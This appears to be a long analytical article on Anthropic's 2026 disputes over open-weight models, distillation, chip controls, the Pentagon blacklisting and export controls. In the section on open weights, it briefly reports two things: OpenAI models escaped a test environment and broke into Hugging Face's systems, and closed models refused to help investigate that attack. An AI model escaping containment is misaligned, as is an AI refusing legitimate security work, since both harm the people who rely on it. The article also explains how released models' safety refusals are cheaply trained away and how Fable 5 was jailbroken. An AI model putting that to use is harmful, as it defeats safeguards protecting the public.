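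In October 2025, long before the dispute over open weights, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups, according to Gizmodo. In July 2026, by then an outside adviser, he wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to PPC Land. In August he said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China carried on without such constraints, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV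 for AI’*.

These critics have interests of their own. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in startups, and startups gain from cheap models. In government he had argued against the kind of state AI laws that Anthropic supported. Misra works for a university, not a rival company, but academics like open weights because they can study them freely.

Joe Lonsdale's criticism is harder to dismiss because he has invested in Anthropic. In September he warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could create an oligopoly, though as an investor he would presumably profit from it. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* reported that he was still proud to back Anthropic. But Palantir, which he co-founded, was among the first companies to sign the industry's letter defending open weights.

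### The industry letter

The chip company Nvidia published the letter, dated Friday 24 July, as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the campaign to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering measures against Chinese laboratories, and the signatories wanted to prevent a wider crackdown.

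They compare open weights with open-source software, whose pioneers in the 1980s rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet. They argue that open weights similarly let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, create competition, and free customers from depending on a single provider.

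The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers can't control a model after releasing its weights, and modified versions are hard to trace. But the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models, and that many independent teams can find flaws in a model they are free to examine.

The letter's signatories ask Washington to give startups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also ask it to distinguish ordinary distillation from theft. The letter doesn't commit any signatory to releasing a model of its own.

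Accounts differ on who led the effort. Axios credited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who promoted the letter in his first post on X. Willison (2026) wrote in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft had shepherded it. Both companies host the text, so they may well have shared the work.

PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July, and Willison reported 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 a day later. Its list includes Notion and Rogo but not Figma, Harvey or Legora, so only some of the companies that compete with Anthropic's products joined the campaign.

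OpenAI and Google were not among the first 25 signatories. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI signed within hours of publication and that Google followed, while Axios says both joined over the weekend after at first abstaining. OpenAI's signature was the more surprising because, two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI's spokesperson had also said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", and the company already had an open model.

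### The protest of 25 July

On the Saturday after the letter came out, supporters of open-weight models held a protest in central San Francisco, which the chief executive of Hugging Face helped organise. According to 凤凰网科技, the protest centred on the fear that Anthropic and OpenAI would together dominate the market. Mahesh Lambe, a researcher who took part, called for intelligence to be democratised.

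In a market with only two sellers, each has less reason to cut prices, and a customer refused by one can turn only to the other. An open-weight model weakens both sellers' position even if few customers use it, because the rest can credibly threaten to switch.

In July this was a fear about the future, since Google also sold frontier models. Open weights would solve only part of the problem. In August Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing, but he pointed out that open models need it too. A company that downloads a model no longer depends on a model maker, but it still depends on whoever sells or rents it chips. Nvidia dominates the chip market even though it advocates competition.

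### What open weights offer

The most obvious benefit of open-weight models is lower cost, partly because a company can choose a model that suits the task. Sorting customer emails doesn't require a model that can help with frontier research. The letter's signatories recommend keeping the most expensive models for the hardest problems and using smaller, specialised ones for everything else. A company can also train an open-weight model further on its own records and keep the improved version.

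Privacy matters more to the businesses that objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage. A bank that runs a model on its own machines sends nothing to the model's maker. The benefit is smaller if the bank rents a copy from a hosting company, because its documents pass through that company's systems, though it can choose among hosts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing.

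Open weights give researchers access that Anthropic doesn't normally sell. Researchers can inspect a model's internal calculations, change them, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Anthropic secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers, which a developer can't do to a copy that a researcher runs. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Even with open weights, researchers often lack the training data or the full training code.

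A downloaded model also keeps working if its maker raises prices, retires it or falls out with a government. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June, when export controls took Fable 5 offline. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because of security concerns, so it used open models that it could run itself. This is the best practical example of the letter's argument about defence, since the restrictions stopped the victim from using closed models to investigate.

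### Whether the rules would favour Anthropic

Officials in Washington were considering restrictions that July mainly because they were worried about Chinese laboratories, not because of public fear. PPC Land, summarising an Axios report, listed earlier ideas such as adding these laboratories to a trade blacklist and making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Other officials had stopped all of these ideas for fear of stifling innovation. Misra's account of how rules come about may therefore explain future laws better than that summer's debate. But measures like these would have helped Anthropic whatever the reason for them.

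Safety testing takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. If testing a model cost $5 million, Anthropic would spend about 0.01% of its annualised revenue, which was $47 billion in May, while a startup with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter. A startup that gave away its weights would also struggle to recover the money from users, since they could run the model without paying it.

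Amodei responds that Anthropic wants exemptions for such companies. He wrote in August that it tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for transparency rules supports his claim. It covered only developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research and capital spending, so the startup in the example would have been exempt.

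Amodei also favours exempting weaker models from testing, but this is less of a concession, because a model too weak to need testing is usually too weak to replace Claude in demanding work. Models like Kimi K3 are the main threat to Anthropic's prices, and Amodei wants sufficiently capable models tested whether they are open or closed.

The same test would also be harder for an open model to pass. Kevin Bryan, the Toronto professor who defended Anthropic in the Journal, said that people immediately break the safety limits on anything released openly, and that nothing can be done about it afterward. For a realistic test, testers would therefore have to remove an open model's safeguards first. Anthropic could pass by adding a filter to its service, while the developer of an open model might have to remove the dangerous ability from the model or not release it.

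Whether this is unfair depends on how dangerous the models are. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it is more dangerous when anyone can remove its safeguards, and a good test should reflect that. So the critics have to show that the rules would burden open developers more than the extra risk justifies. Mishcon de Reya found the concerns about hacking credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

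Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, answered Sacks by comparing AI with restaurants. He argued that large chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is safer. He is right that regulation and competition can coexist. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a rule that drove out two of them would do much more harm than one that closed two restaurants.

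### What a commercial motive can prove

Amodei acknowledged in Anthropic's July post that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal. His warnings could still be true even if Anthropic profits from them. The strongest reason not to dismiss them as a sales tactic is that the letter's signatories agree that developers lose control of a model once they release it, which is the factual basis for the warnings. The two sides disagree about how much harm would follow and whether defenders would gain more than attackers, but researchers can study both questions without knowing Amodei's motives.

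The signatories can also be suspected of self-interest. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, and Shepard (2026) noted that open weights could increase chip sales by spreading AI around the world. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computing power that customers use to run open models, though they also sell Claude. Application builders want cheaper suppliers. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models heavily backed by Nvidia, has lobbied the Trump administration for lighter rules on them. Anthropic's defenders have stakes too. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys" after Sacks's attack in 2025, is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that he said had invested in the company.

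OpenAI and Google don't fit this pattern as neatly. Before either had signed the letter, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named them with Anthropic as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. Both then signed. Anthropic would have given up almost nothing by signing too, since the letter wasn't binding, and it would have avoided a lot of criticism. Its refusal is evidence that it meant what it said, but only modest evidence, because Anthropic may have valued future restrictions more than goodwill, or thought that signing would weaken its case for mandatory testing.

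### Evidence that would separate concern from strategy

Anthropic could have issued the same warnings in July 2026 whether it was sincere or cynical, so the positions Amodei held before he had anything to sell are more informative. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was research director, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing fears of misuse. OpenAI did not yet sell access to its models. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that concern about releasing weights predates Anthropic's business, but also that such fears can be premature.

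Anthropic has also supported rules that would cost it money. It was the only major laboratory to back SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring more transparency from AI developers. In 2026 it endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue violators. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. A company may still welcome a costly rule if it costs competitors more. But if the Massachusetts requirements were simply a good way to protect closed laboratories from open ones, OpenAI should have wanted them too.

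Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, makes its record less consistent. In 2025 the company had repeatedly opposed an attempt to block state AI laws for ten years. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft would override so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. According to his *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Overriding state laws would probably save Anthropic money, so the draft counts somewhat against its image as a company that accepts costly regulation. The draft doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture perfectly either, because small developers would also have had fewer state laws to follow.

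The most damaging claim about Anthropic's intentions comes from an anonymous source. According to PPC Land's summary of the Axios report, the source said that leading laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models. If Anthropic was one of them, Amodei's statement that it had never advocated a ban would be false, and the charge of regulatory capture would be much stronger. But in that summary the source names no laboratory, and "or their allies" could cover many people.

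The investor Gavin Baker said in August, on the podcast Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's claim is weak evidence because it is second-hand and comes from a critic.

Amodei has said that testing should decide whether open models pose a greater risk. Anthropic's motives would be easier to judge if an open model close to the frontier passed independent safety tests. If Anthropic then kept finding new reasons to oppose the model's release, a commercial motive would look much more likely. Accepting the release of a model that could take its customers would be the best evidence yet that its concern is sincere.

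## Anthropic's case on open-weight models, chips and distillation

Dario Amodei argues in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026 that banning Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about the dangers that worry him most. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

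### The dangers Amodei describes

He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger does not depend on whether the weights are public. The most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry, and a rule about which models American companies may use would not affect it.

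He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may add to these risks. But he points out that a ban would restrain only legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers. A criminal gang could still download the weights from a server abroad.

This is a good argument against a ban, but it also counts against his testing proposal. An American testing law can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing untested weights, and attackers could download those too. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because China would also benefit.

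Amodei does not say what should happen to an open model that fails its test. If the developer is barred from releasing it, the rule bans that model, though not open models as a category. His statement that Anthropic has never advocated a ban is therefore narrower than it may sound to a developer of strong open models. He does mention modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched, as a possible way for such models to pass. Broadly, the method confines certain knowledge to a separate part of the model, which the developer could leave out of the public version.

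### Why nobody can recall released weights

The maker of a closed model trains it to refuse some requests, and also runs classifiers on its servers, keeps records and bans abusive customers. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers, only the trained refusals remain. A skilled user can remove these with a little extra training on examples in which the model complies. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost and leaves most of the model's abilities intact, and the user can then share the altered copy.

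If the developer of an open-weight model discovers a danger after release, it can publish a safer version but can't delete the copies people already have. When Anthropic brought back its closed model Fable 5 in July, it added a safeguard that applied to every user at once. The maker of a closed model can correct a bad release decision, so it needs less certainty beforehand that the model is safe.

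Kevin Bryan relied on this difference when he defended Anthropic in the Journal. He studies innovation, not computer security, so his support is better evidence of how widely the fear is shared than of how large the danger is.

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives some evidence that keeping control of a model helps a developer limit misuse. A suspected Russian espionage group used Claude against Ukrainian and European governments, and criminals ran attacks for about three weeks with a stolen API key, but Anthropic could see the activity, ban the accounts and warn other companies. In another case, a researcher outside the United States used Claude for work on dangerous bird flu viruses, but only with Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers block such work on the stronger ones, a limit nobody could have imposed on a downloaded model.

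These are Anthropic's own accounts, and they don't measure how much extra harm open models have caused. Such harm is hard to measure because a developer has no record of what people do with downloaded copies.

Amodei also disputes the industry letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years even in the best case. By contrast, a company can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours of finding it. Hugging Face's use of open models to investigate a break-in therefore supports the letter's claim about hacking but not about pandemics.

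### How far open models trail closed ones

Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. In testimony to a congressional committee, Mahmood (2026) credited the estimate to the research group Epoch AI, which published it in January. The estimate compares countries, but it is a reasonable guide to the gap between open and closed models because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

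Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. Fortune (2026) put K3 close to Fable's level and gave its price as $15 per million tokens received, against Fable's $50. The gap between the two companies was longer than five weeks, because Anthropic had let selected organisations use an earlier Mythos model up to three months before Fable's release. K3 came at most about four months after that early access began, which fits Amodei's estimate that distillation can bring China within "a few months" of the frontier.

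The gap matters for safety because it gives people time to prepare. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, software companies can use the following months to fix flaws before anyone can download a model with the same ability. A gap of four months instead of seven would shorten that time by almost half. The difference would matter less for vaccines since, under Amodei's assumptions, neither period is long enough to develop and distribute them.

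### The argument for chip controls

Amodei bases his case for restricting chips on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing. China makes few advanced chips, so he argues that it can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips. He also wants a crackdown on smuggling. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14%.

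The obvious objection is that Kimi K3 came close to the frontier despite the chip controls. Amodei answers that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese laboratories partly evade the controls. This may well be true, but it makes his view hard to disprove, because he can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame distillation or smuggling if they catch up. A better test would be whether Chinese laboratories kept pace after American companies had largely blocked distillation.

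### The distillation charges

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, saves the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Any reasoning saved with the answers is especially useful because the second model can learn how to work through a problem as well as what to answer. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method".

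Anthropic objected to competitors secretly distilling Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. On 10 June it made a similar charge against Alibaba in a letter to two senators. Reuters, in a report carried by Euronext, put the number of accounts at almost 25,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* said the operators had focused on software engineering and on reasoning by AI agents.

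Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese laboratories. It gave no totals for SenseTime or, this time, for MiniMax.

| Company accused | Date of charge | Period covered | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April–5 June | Over 28.8 million |
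| Alibaba | September | May–July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May–July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would double-count some exchanges. They imply that at least 122 million exchanges took place after 5 June, unless Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Either way, Anthropic missed much of the traffic or failed to stop it for weeks. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign produced as many exchanges in little more than an hour as Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in its February accusation.

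If each of the 16 million exchanges in the February accusation contained 1,000 tokens of answers, they would total 16 billion tokens, well under 1% of the text that developers use in the first stage of training a large model. Even at Fable 5's later price, those tokens would cost only $800,000. So distillation on this scale can't replace the rest of a model's training, but it could be a very cheap way to improve skills such as coding.

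According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges. If this is right, some customers who thought they were using Kimi through Moonshot's service were sending confidential material to Anthropic.

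### How well the evidence supports the charges

Anthropic said it had traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check most of this without Anthropic's records.

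Distillation is hard to attribute because the accounts often belong to resellers. Lawfare described a market that also serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China, where people can't buy Claude directly. Anthropic acknowledged that one network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic's totals depend on how well it separated the two.

Others have made similar accusations. Eleven days before Anthropic's February post, OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, TechInformed reported. In April the White House accused foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning. It named six companies,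 including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and said they had targeted models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Claude, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic therefore probably did not invent the problem, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the laboratories told them.

The charge that Kimi K3 was built on Fable 5 is weaker. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made it in July, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Anthropic's September report also gives the charge little support. It says most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it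 describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

### What the accused companies answer

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply to Kratsios that since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

Xia was counting from Fable's return after the export controls, not from its first release on 9 June. His point still mostly holds when counting from 9 June, because Fable was offline for nearly three weeks in between. Moonshot could hardly have built all of K3 from Fable's answers in the time left, but it could have used some in the last stages of training. The timing also doesn't affect the charge that Moonshot had distilled older Claude models.

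The Chinese government gave the fullest reply. On the day of Amodei's post, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after American ones to depend on distillation, and that many American companies themselves distilled Chinese models.

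Fortune reported an example of the last practice, in which the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to build on, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts. The example shows that distillation is ordinary, which Anthropic accepts, but it does not rebut the charge of fraud.

Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called Anthropic's accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in the state-owned Global Times. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

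The ministry's legal case is stronger. An intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies were lobbying instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June, in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that existing export controls didn't cover distillation either. Using stolen payment cards is plainly illegal, but it is much less clear that training on a model's answers is theft.

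### Published books and a rival's answers

Maple's founder, Mark Suman, complained to the Journal that Anthropic itself distilled "the entire Internet without paying royalties". Axios reported that critics also considered Anthropic an awkward messenger because it had settled a copyright lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

In that case, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, which needs no permission under American copyright law. But he found that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, so it doesn't establish that AI companies owe royalties for training.

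Suman's comparison is partly right. In both cases a developer takes material that others spent money and effort to make, trains a model on it without their consent, and sells the result. A writer whose work helped train Claude may now compete with it for commissions. A distiller who pays for access at least pays Anthropic for the tokens, whereas most authors of text on the open web received nothing.

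Distilling Claude differs from training on web pages and books in two important ways. People who publish on the public web let anyone read their pages, while Anthropic's customers agree not to use Claude to develop competing models. A distilled model is also a more direct substitute for its source. No single book contains the ability to debug a program and explain the result, but a developer can collect millions of examples of Claude doing this and use them to build a cheaper product for the same customers.

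The pirated books weaken the first of these distinctions. Anthropic's September report defines illicit distillation as covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale, and Anthropic's own collection of pirated books fits much of that description. This makes it hard for the company to claim that it has always respected other people's work. Its warning about safety is stronger, since it doesn't depend on who deserves to profit. According to the report, Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model, but dangerous abilities can, even when the copied exchanges contain little about dangerous subjects.

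### Whether Anthropic's position moved

Amodei says he has held the same views for many years, and set them out in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, six months before the July post. Anthropic's February post on distillation supports his claim on the main policies. In it, the company backed chip controls, called for coordinated action against distillation, and did not ask for a ban on open-weight models.

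Anthropic emphasized the danger of openness less in July than in February. Its February post explained the danger first as a loss of safeguards, and warned that "this risk multiplies" if laboratories open-sourced distilled models. In July, Amodei wrote that the open weights were "far less relevant" than the authoritarian state behind the operations. The two statements are compatible, because a public model can spread dangerous abilities more widely even if a secret military model worries Amodei more.

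Anthropic also changed how it explained the link between chips and distillation. In February, it stressed that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so chip controls would limit it. In July, Amodei stressed that distillation requires far fewer chips than ordinary training, so it helps China get round the controls. Both can be true, but the July version implies that chip controls alone won't stop distillation.

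The July wording was more welcoming to open models, and it came while Anthropic was under heavy criticism for opposing them, so the change may have been partly tactical. But Amodei did not drop any of the restrictions he wanted, and he still refused to endorse the industry letter's claims about safety.

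## How Anthropic came to be at odds with the US government and its rivals

When Anthropic refused to sign the open-weight letter in July 2026, it had been in dispute with the US government for five months. The Pentagon had blacklisted it in the winter, and in June the Commerce Department had forced its best models offline. Anthropic was also campaigning for AI laws that Trump's AI adviser had attacked. Its supporters think it is suffering for its principles, while some officials say it is unusually hard to deal with.

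### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down, based mostly on facts that neither side disputes.

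In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold many separate records about a person, and AI could combine such records for millions of people into detailed pictures of their lives. If Amodei was right, a promise to obey the law would not restrain the Pentagon much. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

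The Pentagon did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto. He gave the company three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

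Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought that a supplier that controlled lawful military uses created too much uncertainty for operations.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into their contracts.

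Talks continued into early March. In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

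| | California, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether motive matters | Yes, the law is about sabotage and malicious acts | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To retaliate for Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
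| Outcome | Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under this law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The judges upheld the designation under this law, 2–1 |

The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In California the government backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Anthropic can't see, alter or switch off a model running on Pentagon systems.

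The appeals court found a different risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic decides through training how each version behaves. The same is true of every company that sells AI models. Anthropic differed because it had said openly which uses it would not allow. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress meant the law for deceptive acts, not for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She added that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

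The courts' disagreement about motive is harder to explain, because they looked at largely the same events. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract clause, and he carried it out when the deadline passed, which supports the appeals court. But Anthropic's refusal of the clause was a reason to end its contract, and doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing unrelated business with the company. Lin pointed to Hegseth's post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance", and to Michael's complaint that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Her finding of retaliation is more convincing for the wider bans than for the narrower designation that the appeals court reviewed.

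For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts that contractors build. Lin's ruling blocks the bans on other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Some contractors may still decide that Claude isn't worth the trouble. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

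On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The prediction rests on a small number of cases, three major ones since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

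### The export controls of June 2026

Relations with the rest of the government had improved by the spring. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had re-engaged with Anthropic, and officials wanted to use Mythos against cyberattacks. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out that in May, government lawyers were defending the blacklisting in court while other officials worked out how to adopt Mythos.

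Around the beginning of June, the White House threatened Anthropic with export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to a technology. The White House had learned that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A person close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access and hadn't needed the threat to do so.

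Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to say that people could jailbreak the new models, or get around their safeguards. The call was surprising because Amazon sells Claude and has invested heavily in Anthropic. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

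On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A person at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic left them up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the models. It then shut the models down for everyone. Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who told him that this was the goal.

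Anthropic wanted to keep selling Fable while it dealt with any weaknesses. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had never claimed that Fable's safeguards were perfect. It had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult, and to catch the rest through monitoring. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw this small, no company could release a new one.

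Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Anthropic had chosen to show her that report, but other cybersecurity specialists later wrote in an open letter that leading models from other companies had the same problem. The government, however, ran its own tests, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), and its AI testing centre and the National Security Agency then told Anthropic that its first changes weren't good enough.

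Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists. One agency after another approved the changes. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again the next day.

The dispute was over, but the government now had an informal veto over new models. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. A person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". In early July, OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 while it had daily technical discussions about releasing the model.

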